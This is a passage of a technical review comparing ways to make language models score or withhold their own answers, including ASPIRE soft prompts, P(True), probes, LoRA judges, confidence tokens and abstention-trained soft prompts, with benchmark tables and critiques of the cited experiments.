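A developer also can't know when to reverse the score without labelled answers. On TriviaQA, P(True) has an AUROC of 60.8% with GPT2-Medium, 47.6% with GPT2-Large and 40.6% with GPT2-XL. Reversing the score helps GPT2-XL but would reduce GPT2-Medium's AUROC to 39.2%. The better direction also varies between datasets for the same model, since GPT2-XL has an AUROC of 52.8% on CoQA. Choosing the direction is a very small amount of training, because it uses labels to make one binary choice for each model and dataset.

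With the first prompt, 11 of the 36 prompted results for models are below 50%, most of them only slightly. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) similarly reports an AUROC of about 46% for P(True) with an OPT model on CoQA, where semantic entropy reaches 73% to 74%. P(True) reaches 55% with LLaMA, a later family of open models.

Chen and colleagues don't explain the reversals. One possible cause is the way they compute P(True), which they describe as the likelihood that the next token is "True". They don't mention dividing by the combined likelihood of "True" and "False". Without that division, the score also depends on the combined likelihood, which a question that leads to wrong answers could raise for reasons unrelated to the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the written question does include the division and its AUROC is still only 43.3% for GPT2-XL on TriviaQA.

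### Does prompting fail in larger models?

Chen and colleagues also prompted the untrained OPT-30B, which has 11 times as many parameters as OPT-2.7B, to judge its own answers. On TriviaQA, OPT-30B answers 39.4% of questions correctly, compared with 29.2% for OPT-2.7B with the first prompt. Yet ranking OPT-30B's answers using the written question gives an AUACC of 36.9%, compared with 55.1% for ASPIRE on the smaller model. They conclude that "self-evaluation approaches are not effective for high capacity LLMs".

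The evidence for OPT models supports a narrower version of this conclusion. The table gives the AUROC of both forms of prompting on untrained OPT models.

| Model | Written question: CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD | P(True): CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 52.7% | 61.2% | 51.4% | 50.6% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| OPT-1.3B | 52.9% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 53.2% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.3% | 59.0% | 59.1% | 51.8% | 56.9% | 49.4% |
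| OPT-30B | 51.1% | 48.9% | 57.3% | 51.3% | 45.6% | 54.3% |

Increasing the size of an OPT model from 350 million to 30 billion parameters doesn't make these two prompts work. The scores don't improve consistently with size, and on TriviaQA both are lowest for the 30-billion-parameter model.

Generalizing from OPT-30B to high-capacity models is much less justified, because OPT-30B gets most trivia questions wrong and many stronger models exist. The written question that Ren and colleagues used worked on PaLM-2 Large but not on GPT-3, and P(True) improved with size in Anthropic's models, which suggests that success depends on how a model was trained as well as on its size. Prompting can still do poorly on newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 64.4% for the stated certainty of Llama 3.1 8B on one version of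 TriviaQA, compared with 75.6% for perplexity, and *Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports between 57% and 60% for P(True) on that dataset.

The comparison with OPT-30B also omits likelihood and entropy, the scores that work best on untrained models, although Chen and colleagues report them for all the smaller models. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT-30B on 8,000 other TriviaQA questions. When they counted only exact matches as right, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82.8% and length-normalised entropy had 80.8%. By that standard, the model was right 39.4% of the time, the same as in the ASPIRE experiment.

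These figures allow a rough estimate of the missing result. For OPT-2.7B with the first prompt, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 81.6% on TriviaQA and achieves 68% of the possible gain in AUACC. If it achieved the same share on OPT-30B, the AUACC would be about 64%. If it achieved only 59%, as it does on the untrained OPT-2.7B, the AUACC would be about 61%. Both estimates are well above the 55.1% that ASPIRE achieves on the smaller model.

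On TriviaQA, an untrained OPT-30B with a suitable score would probably be the better selective answering system, though it is a larger model and would need ten extra samples per question. The advantage that Chen and colleagues found for the smaller model depends on ranking the larger one's answers by a score that is worse than chance. On CoQA and SQuAD, the smaller model with its first prompt also gives more accurate answers than OPT-30B, so the choice of score does not fully explain ASPIRE's lead there. Training both prompts on OPT-30B would show the effect of size under the same method, but Chen and colleagues did not have the computing resources to train models larger than 2.7 billion parameters.

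### Controls that the experiment lacks

Chen and colleagues used labelled answers to 50,000 questions to train the learned prompt, but they don't report using any to choose the words "The answer is" for the written question. The gap of 20 to 25 points therefore combines the effects of using labels and using learned vectors, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a developer could get by using the same labels to find better words.

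A better prompt than "The answer is" might improve the results a good deal. OPT and GPT-2 learned to continue ordinary text, where the most natural continuation of that phrase is an answer, such as "vitamin K". Both "correct" and "wrong" are unlikely to come next, and their relative probabilities may depend more on the phrase than on whether the answer being judged is right. A fair control would try many prompts and word pairs on held-out answers from each model, then test the best combination on new questions.

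Worked examples are another way to use labels without training. The P(True) prompt that Chen and colleagues print has none, although Kuhn and colleagues point out that the method's inventors found it did not work well without them. Kuhn and colleagues used ten examples with OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and P(True) still did much worse than semantic entropy on both CoQA and TriviaQA. Examples alone would therefore probably not have made prompting work well in the ASPIRE experiment, although limited computing power meant that Kuhn and colleagues used only half as many as the 20 in the original work.

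The experiment combines the learned judgement with likelihood but tests the prompted scores only on their own. A further control would combine the written question's score with likelihood too. The written question has an AUROC of only 50.8% on CoQA, so it could hardly add anything there. A small gain is possible on TriviaQA and SQuAD, where it reaches 56% and 57%. To match what the trained prompt adds to likelihood, that gain would have to reach 2.7 points of AUROC on TriviaQA and 6.9 on SQuAD.

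The experiment also includes no other trained judge. A probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the answer could learn from the same labels, with no soft prompt and no extra pass through the model. If it ranked answers as well as ASPIRE does, the benefit would come from the labels rather than from the soft prompt. A simpler classifier, using only the answer's likelihood and length, would test whether the learned judgement reflects the content of an answer beyond the format that the grader prefers. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Varshney and Baral, who trained a separate model to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they don't compare ASPIRE with it.

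Chance variation is a smaller concern. With 8,000 test questions, an AUROC near 84% has a standard error of about half a point, so the choice of questions can't easily explain ASPIRE's gains. Retraining the same prompt from a different starting point could change the result by more than that, and Chen and colleagues report only one figure for each model and dataset, with no range over several training runs. But the gains appear in all six models, so they are unlikely to come from a few lucky runs.

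The largest gap for practical use is transfer. Each judging prompt was tested on questions from its own training dataset, with the same question style, answer length and grading, but a deployed system will get other kinds of question. Kuhn and colleagues warn that trained confidence methods seem unreliable on unfamiliar data. They cite the P(IK) experiments of Kadavath and colleagues, where a classifier trained on trivia had an AUROC 26 points lower on missing words than on trivia. A judge that also reads the answer may transfer better. But if ASPIRE's TriviaQA judge lost as much on a new task, its AUROC would fall from 76.4% to about 51%, no better than the written question on CoQA.

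## Probes, adapters and confidence tokens trained for the same task

Chen and colleagues tested only one kind of trained judge, a soft prompt, so their experiment can't show whether it makes better use of labelled answers than other kinds. Later researchers used newer models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to compare prompting with probes, LoRA adapters and special confidence tokens trained on the same kind of labels.

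### Fixed weights and fixed features

All of these methods can leave the model's weights unchanged. They differ in what they do to its features, the internal states it computes for the question and answer.

A probe takes the features as given. The simplest kind reads the state h from one layer, at the last token of the answer, and computes

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets only the weights w and the number b. The probe can therefore fail even when the state holds all the information needed to judge the answer. Suppose one number in the state, u, is 1 if the question is about blood clotting and −1 if it is about scurvy. Another, v, is 1 if the answer is vitamin K and −1 if it is vitamin C. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, so the answer is right when u and v are equal. The probe's sums are b + w₁ + w₂ and b − w₁ − w₂ for the two right combinations, and b + w₁ − w₂ and b − w₁ + w₂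 for the two wrong ones. Each pair is centered on b, so the AUROC is 50% for any choice of weights. A probe with a hidden layer could compare u with v, but it would still read only the state at one position and one layer.

A soft prompt placed after the answer also leaves the states of the question and answer unchanged, but it adds positions where the model computes new states. These positions can attend to the whole question and answer at every layer, so the model's later layers could make the comparison that a linear probe can't.

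A LoRA adapter changes the computation at every position. Where the model multiplies a state x by a fixed weight matrix W, the adapter adds a learned correction:

output = W x + s × B A x

W doesn't change, and s is a constant. A and B are long, thin matrices because their shared dimension r, the rank, is usually small. The table compares the three methods on OPT-2.7B, assuming rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of all 32 layers.

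| Judge | Learned numbers | States of the question and answer | Extra work after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2,561 | unchanged | one weighted sum |
| Soft prompt of 50 vectors | 128,000 | unchanged | one pass over 50 positions |
| LoRA adapter | 2,621,440 | changed | question and answer processed again, unless the adapter was on while answering |

Leaving the adapter on while the model answers avoids the reprocessing, but it may change the answers themselves.

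### Prompting against training after ASPIRE

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared prompting with three trained judges on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. They collected about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets, including science exams, commonsense questions and maths problems, and set aside 2,000 to rescale the probabilities. The unmodified model wrote the answers, so every judge scored the same ones.

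They tested the judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, in its original form and in an open-ended version without the answer options. MMLU is not one of the 16 training datasets, which makes this a harder test than ASPIRE's, where training and test questions came from the same dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. On five subjects, its estimates of the model's accuracy differed from human estimates by 8.7 points on average, compared with 16.8 for a program that checked whether the model's answer contained the reference answer. Wrong answers marked correct and correct answers marked wrong cancel out in these estimates, so the individual labels may be less accurate than the 8.7-point difference suggests.

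The first judge, a probe, is a small neural network that reads the features from the model's last layer. The second keeps this network and adds rank-8 LoRA adapters to the model. The third, called LoRA + Prompt, replaces the network with a written question about whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and trains the adapters so that the model gives the right option a high probability.

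The probe beat prompting on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, it did worse than LoRA + Prompt, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that good performance there requires training through the model. When prompted, larger and more accurate models ranked their answers slightly better but were no better calibrated. Llama 2 7B was the weakest of the models with a trained judge, but it still ranked its answers much better than the best prompted model did.

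Stated confidence had an AUROC about as high as that of the weaker trained judges, but it stayed poorly calibrated after rescaling. A score based on ten sampled answers was well calibrated but ranked answers poorly. When the threshold is chosen on labelled answers, stated confidence is the better of the two.

Kapoor and colleagues also varied the number of graded answers from 200 to 20,000. About 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler baselines and were "almost as valuable as 20,000 points", and the benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000. ASPIRE generated ten answers for each training question, so even its smallest training set, with 1,000 questions, had more labelled answers than Kapoor and colleagues needed. This supports the suspicion that ASPIRE's weak results at that size came from training its two prompts on too few questions, not from having too few labels for the judge.

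LoRA can pull a model far from its original behaviour, so they added a penalty for changing the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If p is the original distribution over the next token, q the new one and m their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Averaged over the six models, the penalty reduced calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% and raised AUROC from 70.2% to 71.6%.

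### Questions unlike the training data

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the judges on subjects and formats missing from their training. The 16 training datasets contain almost no social science, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on the rest. After training on multiple-choice questions, it outperformed a probe trained on open-ended questions when both were tested on open-ended ones. The probe did not transfer well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. On a set that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, LoRA + Prompt gave the unanswerable ones lower confidence than prompting did.

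The test least like the training data was on code, since no training dataset included programming. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy programming problems. The prompted score in the table is a form of P(True).

| Model | Right solutions | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: LoRA + Prompt | Calibration error: prompted | Calibration error: LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 of 62 | 56.9% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 46.4% |
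| Mistral 7B | 17 of 62 | 66.2% | 85.1% | 70.2% | 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 47.1% | 70.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |

So few solutions are correct that chance can strongly affect the AUROC. For a score unrelated to correctness, the AUROC's standard deviation would be 21 points for Llama 2, 8 for Mistral and 9 for Mistral Instruct. Llama 2's 80.0% is therefore only 1.4 standard deviations above chance, while Mistral's 85.1% is more than four above. The Mistral result is good evidence that a trained judge can rank answers to an unfamiliar task. However, two of the three calibration errors rose and all three are large, so reusing the judge's old threshold on such a task would be risky.

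In a further experiment with 181 people, some participants saw Mistral 7B Instruct's answers to exam questions with a confidence score beside each. They agreed with the model more often when a trained judge's score was high, and they largely ignored randomly generated scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy. Each condition had about 20 people, and Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary.

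### Confidence tokens

A model can also learn new words for its judgement. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, add two tokens to the vocabulary, one meaning "confident" and one meaning "unconfident". Their method, Self-REF, starts each token's embedding at the average of the existing ones. The model answers the training questions, and each answer gets the token that matches its label. Training then adjusts the new embeddings and a set of LoRA adapters with these losses:

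right answer: −log P(answer | question) − log P(confident | question, answer)

wrong answer: −log P(unconfident | question, answer)

When an answer is wrong, the loss leaves out the answer's own tokens, because training on them would teach the model to say "Vitamin C" as well as to doubt it. Chuang and colleagues found that this omission improved the results. The score is calculated from the probabilities of the two confidence tokens, using the same formula as ASPIRE's P(correct).

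ASPIRE finishes training for answering before it starts training for judging those answers, while Self-REF trains for both at once. Self-REF's results are harder to interpret because its model also gets better at answering as it learns to judge.

The main test was routing, in which a small model answers the questions it scores highly and passes the others to Llama 3 70B. The table shows the smallest share of questions that Llama 3 8B had to pass on for the system to match the larger model's accuracy (lower is better).

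| Score | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| "Yes" or "No" to a written question | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Probability of the answer, fine-tuned | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

The gap between Self-REF and the prompted scores overstates the benefit of a trained judge, because the prompted models weren't trained on the task's answers. The fine-tuned model's answer probability is a fairer baseline. Self-REF beats it by a large margin on MMLU and MedQA, but by only five points on GSM8K, where the answer is a worked calculation. Neither comparison holds the answers fixed.

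Chuang and colleagues ran a test closer to abstention by removing the right option from half the questions in MMLU and OpenbookQA. Any answer to these questions is wrong, so it should get a low confidence score. Self-REF separated the altered questions from the intact ones better than the other scores on both datasets and with both small models (Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), although it was not trained on such questions.

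Self-REF transferred less well to a new dataset than its paper suggests. When trained on OpenbookQA and tested on MMLU, Llama had to pass on 70% of the questions for help, compared with 39% when trained on MMLU itself. Chuang and colleagues call the loss "slight", which fits Mistral (75% compared with 70%), but the share of questions Llama answered without help halved, from 61% to 30%.

The reported calibration figures deserve little weight because they seem inconsistent. On GSM8K, Self-REF with Llama has an expected calibration error of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400. Under the usual definitions, perfectly calibrated probabilities have a Brier score of at most 0.25, so nearly calibrated ones could hardly reach 0.400.

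### Training the stated number

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, keep ordinary stated confidence and train the model to choose better numbers. After its answer, the model reaches the point where it would write a confidence from 0 to 100. The method takes the probability qᵢ of each number i, rescaled so that they add up to 1, and compares the numbers with a label y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

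loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i ÷ 100)²

If the model answers "Vitamin C" and gives "90" a probability of 0.9 and "10" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.73. Swapping the two probabilities would reduce the loss to 0.09.

The labels are only ever right or wrong, yet this loss teaches the model to state numbers in between. If answers like this one are right with probability η, the average loss is

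η × (1 − η) + Σ qᵢ × (i ÷ 100 − η)²

The model's choice of number affects only the sum, which is smallest when the model puts all the probability on the number nearest to η. For an answer with an even chance of being right, always stating "50" gives an average loss of 0.25, while stating "0" half the time and "100" the other half gives 0.5. Unlike ASPIRE's formula, this one doesn't give right and wrong answers equal total weight regardless of how common they are, so it doesn't itself push the stated confidence away from the true frequency.

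Li and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer per question. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and four other datasets. Average AUROC across the five datasets rose from 59.2% to 67.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 61.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 52.2% to 68.1% for Ministral 8B. Calibration error fell by 9 to 25 points.

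These gains are measured against untrained stated confidence, a weak form of prompting. The appendix compares ConfTuner with P(True) on Llama and with two linear classifiers that read the frozen model's final state. One classifier starts from random weights and the other from a copy of the model's output layer.

| Score, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | GSM8K | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error |
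|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 68.8% | 50.3% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 27.7% |
| P(True), untrained | 71.3% | 70.3% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 34.3% |
| Frozen features, random start | 68.2% | 60.3% | 64.4% | 59.6% | 54.3% | 61.3% | 20.0% |
| Frozen features, copied start | 73.6% | 65.2% | 68.7% | 64.2% | 56.3% | 65.6% | 13.1% |
| ConfTuner | 73.8% | 70.1% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 57.4% | 67.4% | 10.8% |

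The paper prints a mean AUROC of 63.4% for the random start, but its five values average 61.3%.

ConfTuner's mean AUROC is only half a point higher than P(True)'s, and its AUROC on TriviaQA is more than nine points lower. Ties may be one reason, since ConfTuner states a whole number while P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1. ConfTuner's main advantage over P(True) is better calibration, but rescaling P(True) with some of the same labelled answers might also have removed much of that advantage, without changing how P(True) ranks the answers. So a written question ranked the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 about as well as a trained judge did, provided the developer read the probability of "True" instead of asking for a number.

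When the trained Llama stated its confidence before answering, its mean AUROC was 64.3%, three points lower than when it answered first. Seeing the answer helps a model judge whether it is correct, but the model can do nearly as well from the question alone.

### How far fixed features suffice

The two classifiers complicate the conclusion that Kapoor and colleagues drew about open-ended questions. A well-initialized linear layer on frozen features achieved 78% of ConfTuner's gain in AUROC over untrained stated confidence, so part of the randomly initialized classifier's weakness came from its training rather than from missing information. The features may also have been better suited to the task in this experiment, because the model had already read a request to state its confidence.

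*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that simple probes can do well. The researchers wanted to mark invented names, dates and citations while a model writes a long reply. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the entities in about 25,000 training replies from five models. When the researchers planted 904 errors in other texts, this labelling procedure caught 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

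Their linear probe reads the state of every token at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and gives a probability pᵢ that the token belongs to an invented entity. An entity can span several tokens of which only one is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The loss therefore combines a term for each token i with a term for the highest-scoring token in each labelled span s:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ cᵢ × BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, highest p in s)

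BCE is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. The weight cᵢ is ten times as large for tokens inside entities as for other tokens. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the most informative one. A second version adds LoRA adapters to the layers below the probe. The table shows AUROC on short trivia answers, entities in long factual replies (LongFact) and solutions to maths problems, which the training data did not include.

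| Score | TriviaQA: 8B | TriviaQA: 70B | LongFact: 8B | LongFact: 70B | MATH: 8B | MATH: 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 93.8% | 84.2% | 74.2% | 71.2% | 78.2% | 68.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 91.0% | 81.0% | 71.9% | 71.4% | 85.2% | 79.3% |
| Linear probe | 91.8% | 94.8% | 85.4% | 86.7% | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| LoRA probe | 96.5% | 98.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 87.5% |

The models are Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Adapters improve the linear probe's results by one to five points. On the smaller model, one untrained score beats the linear probe on trivia and a different one beats it on maths, so the results clearly favour a probe only on long text and on the larger model.

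Obeso and colleagues also asked both models whether a given sentence in their reply contained a hallucination. Asking gave an AUROC of 81% to 89% on TriviaQA but only 58% to 68% on long replies. They then trained LoRA adapters to answer this question with "Yes" or "No", which worked only marginally better than asking without training. This conflicts with the result of Kapoor and colleagues, whose best judge was a LoRA adapter with a written question. Obeso and colleagues had already searched at length for a good prompt, which left less room for training to improve the answers, and they acknowledge that choosing the prompt and training the adapters together might have worked better. Their result is still a reason for caution about ASPIRE, which also reads its judgement from the probabilities of two words.

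In principle, a soft prompt can do more than a linear probe and less than a LoRA adapter. On newer models, the gap in AUROC between probes and LoRA adapters was about two points in ConfTuner's tests and one to five in those of Obeso and colleagues, so a soft prompt that fell between them would perform much like either. But soft prompts can be hard to train on smaller models, so a probe could also perform better. Neither Chen and colleagues nor these four later papers compared a soft prompt with a probe or a LoRA judge trained on the same labels, which would settle the order.

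### What an adapter does to the answers

Obeso and colleagues leave the adapters on while the model writes, so each token gets its score immediately. They measured how this changes Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, the KL divergence compares the new and original next-token distributions. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the changed model's replies to the original's, with 50% meaning no difference.

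| Judge | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 85.4% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 89.4% |
| LoRA, light next-token penalty | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 89.4% |
| LoRA, strong KL penalty | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 89.0% |

The light penalty is the default in most of their experiments, so the best detection scores for this model came with clearly worse writing. They recommend the strong penalty, which removed the damage and lowered AUROC by only 0.4 points.

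ConfTuner's adapters are also active while the model answers. Llama's accuracy fell on all five datasets, by 4.4 points on StrategyQA, 3.0 on HotpotQA and less on the others. The trained and untrained models were therefore judging slightly different answers, which makes the comparison of their AUROCs somewhat uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this by using the original model to answer and the adapted one to judge, but the text must then be processed a second time. A judging prompt placed after the answer needs neither a penalty nor a second pass, which is the strongest practical argument for ASPIRE's design over LoRA.

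How useful any of these scores is for withholding answers depends on the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token's score passed 0.5. The share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and accuracy on those rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The system withheld 83% of the wrong answers (which fell from 54.9% to 9.5% of all questions) and 55% of the right ones (from 21.2% to 9.6%). They consider this too great a loss for practical use.

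### One model judging another

A model can be trained to judge answers written by a different model. Kapoor and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to judge the answers of Llama 2 7B, and it ranked them better than Llama 2 did after the same kind of training. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge answers from GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. The trained Llama model had a mean AUROC of 62.8%, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Prompting GPT-4o three times and averaging its confidence did slightly better, at 64.1%, but costs more.

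Obeso and colleagues tested all pairings of five models as judge and writer. A LoRA probe usually scored only two to four points lower on another model's text than on its own model's. Larger models made better judges, and every judge did better on text from smaller models. A probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did about equally well whether it was trained on labeled replies from that model or from Llama 3.1 8B.

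A developer who can only reach a model through a text interface can still use a trained judge by running a second, open model on the answers. This takes more compute than a probe or soft prompt, because those reuse states the answering model has already computed.

Probes transferred less evenly between kinds of text. Linear probes trained on long replies scored less than five points below trivia-trained probes on trivia answers, but the trivia-trained probes scored about ten points below them on long replies, however many training examples they had. ASPIRE's judges learned only from short answers, so they might lose at least as much on the paragraphs people now expect from a chat model.

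### Why the results for prompting disagree

Li and colleagues tested how well Llama 3.1 8B judges its own answers on TriviaQA and found an AUROC of 60.2% for stated confidence and 77.5% for P(True). Obeso and colleagues report at least 81% for their question about hallucinations. Both groups used the same model and source of questions, so something else must explain the range of about 20 points.

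The apparent advantage of training depends heavily on how the prompted model is asked for its confidence. The 17-point difference between stated confidence and P(True) comes from one paper that tested both under nearly identical conditions. Reports that compare a trained judge only with stated confidence tend to make training look better than reports that also include P(True).

The way the test questions were selected probably explains some of the rest. For their TriviaQA test, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. A question that the model answers correctly half the time has a 6% chance of passing this filter, while one it answers correctly 95% of the time has a 77% chance. The filter removes most of the borderline cases, which are the hardest to judge, so it raises the AUROC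 of every method. Token entropy reaches 93.8% on the filtered questions without any training.

The advantage of training over prompting also depends on the measure. Kapoor and colleagues begin by claiming that prompting is insufficient for good calibration, and ConfTuner's results for P(True) support this, with an average calibration error of 34%. But the same P(True) scores rank answers nearly as well as the trained model's scores do, so the case for training is weaker for selective answering than either paper's headline claim suggests.

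The studies also used different models. Llama 3.3 70B was substantially better than the 8-billion-parameter model at judging its own sentences, while prompted OPT and GPT-2 models stayed close to chance in the ASPIRE experiments. Chen and colleagues' gap of 20 to 25 points between a learned and a written prompt is therefore unlikely to carry over to recent models on short factual questions. The gap may still hold on long replies, because prompting failed there even with a 70-billion-parameter model and a prompt chosen after many trials.

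## Training a soft prompt to make the model decline

The judges compared so far score each answer, and the answer is shown only if its score passes a threshold applied outside the model. A developer can instead train a soft prompt that makes the model itself reply "I don't know". *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Responsible Contrastive Soft Prompting (RCSP), using newer models than those in the ASPIRE experiments.

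### What an operator can still change

Suppose a model answers the vitamin question with "Vitamin C" and a judge scores the answer at 0.3. A medical service with a threshold of 0.8 withholds the answer, while a quiz app with a threshold of 0.2 shows it. Both can change their thresholds later without retraining, and a pharmacist who reviews withheld answers can see the model's answer. A model trained to decline returns either "Vitamin C" or "I don't know". If it declines, the operator has no answer to review, and if it answers, the operator can't tell how close it came to declining.

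Changing the training reward gives the operator little control over how often the model answers. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen reward for abstaining. They trained separate models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of nine combinations of starting model and dataset, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In a wider test on Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered nearly everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little at higher rewards.

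Stating a threshold in the prompt doesn't work much better. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to abstain when their chance of being right was below a given threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points instead of raising it. When Moon applied the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated P(True), the same increase cut the share of questions answered from 46% to 4%. But an outside threshold still needs suitable labels. After recalibration on TriviaQA, the 75% threshold did worse on PopQA than never answering.

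Giving up this control might be worthwhile if training made models better at choosing which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues found that, at the same coverage, TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model did when semantic entropy was used to filter its answers. But the two methods were almost equally good at withholding wrong answers, and TruthRL's advantage came from answering better. When the researchers trained a model only for accuracy and ranked its answers with a probe, its error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, although TruthRL had the lower error rate in 10 of the 27 comparisons.

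*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement. Compared with recalibrated P(True), a LoRA judge trained on the fixed model's answers raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, even this judge scored worse than always abstaining.

### How RCSP trains the prompt

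RCSP places its soft prompt before the question, so the prompt can change the answer, as ASPIRE's first prompt does. Training uses 8,600 triples from the HaluEval and TruthfulQA datasets, each with a question, a false answer and a true answer. It also uses 27,000 TriviaQA questions with only their true answers.

For the vitamin question, the false answer h could be "Vitamin C" and the true answer f "Vitamin K". The method adds a third target, a, which is a reply such as "I don't know". The loss for a triple is

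contrastive loss = (1 − μ) × CE(a) + μ × CE(f) − λ × CE(h) + β × KL

CE, the cross-entropy, is the loss that trains ASPIRE's first prompt, so lowering it makes a reply more likely. The first two terms reward abstaining and answering truly. The third has a minus sign, so training makes the false answer less likely. The KL term penalizes moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the original model. The TriviaQA questions have a simpler loss, with its own weight for staying close to the original model:

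utility loss = CE(f) + β′ × KL

The schedule for μ shifts the emphasis from abstaining to answering during training. On Gemma, μ rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.9 over the first 60% of training, so the weight on "I don't know" falls from 0.6 to 0.1. On Llama, μ reaches 1 after 70% of training, so no term in the loss rewards abstaining for the remaining 30%. Siddiqui and colleagues intend the model to learn to abstain first and then to answer where it can, so that it doesn't become too cautious.

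The other terms have to counterbalance the term against the false answer, because its gradient grows as the false answer becomes less likely. If the model gives a false token a probability p, the size of the gradient with respect to that token's logit is proportional to λ × (1 − p), which rises from 0.5λ to 0.99λ as p falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

This push can also affect the true answer when both answers start with the same word, as "Vitamin C" and "Vitamin K" do. If each answer has two tokens, the contrastive loss rewards "Vitamin" with weight μ ÷ 2 and penalizes it with weight λ ÷ 2. On Gemma, λ is 1 and μ never exceeds 0.9, so this triple makes "Vitamin" less likely throughout training. That favours "I don't know" whether or not the model knows the answer. The KL term and the TriviaQA questions work against this effect.

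### Results on five datasets

Siddiqui and colleagues used versions of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B trained only to predict text. The Gemma prompt has 40 vectors and 1,157,120 trained parameters, equal to 0.009% of the model's parameter count. That total exactly matches 40 vectors of 3,840 numbers each plus a small network that transforms them. If the prompt was trained this way, the developer can run the network once after training and keep only the 153,600 numbers it produces.

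GPT-4.1 graded each reply as right, wrong or abstaining, and counted off-topic replies as wrong. The written alternatives were an instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure, a set of 11 emotional phrases, and Plan-and-Solve (an instruction to plan before answering). The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and abstaining replies, in that order, and omits the emotional phrases, which never gave the best result.

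| Model and dataset | No prompt | "I don't know" instruction | Plan-and-Solve | RCSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 38.0 / 58.0 / 4.0 | 36.0 / 54.7 / 9.3 | 37.7 / 56.7 / 5.7 | 39.0 / 55.0 / 6.0 |
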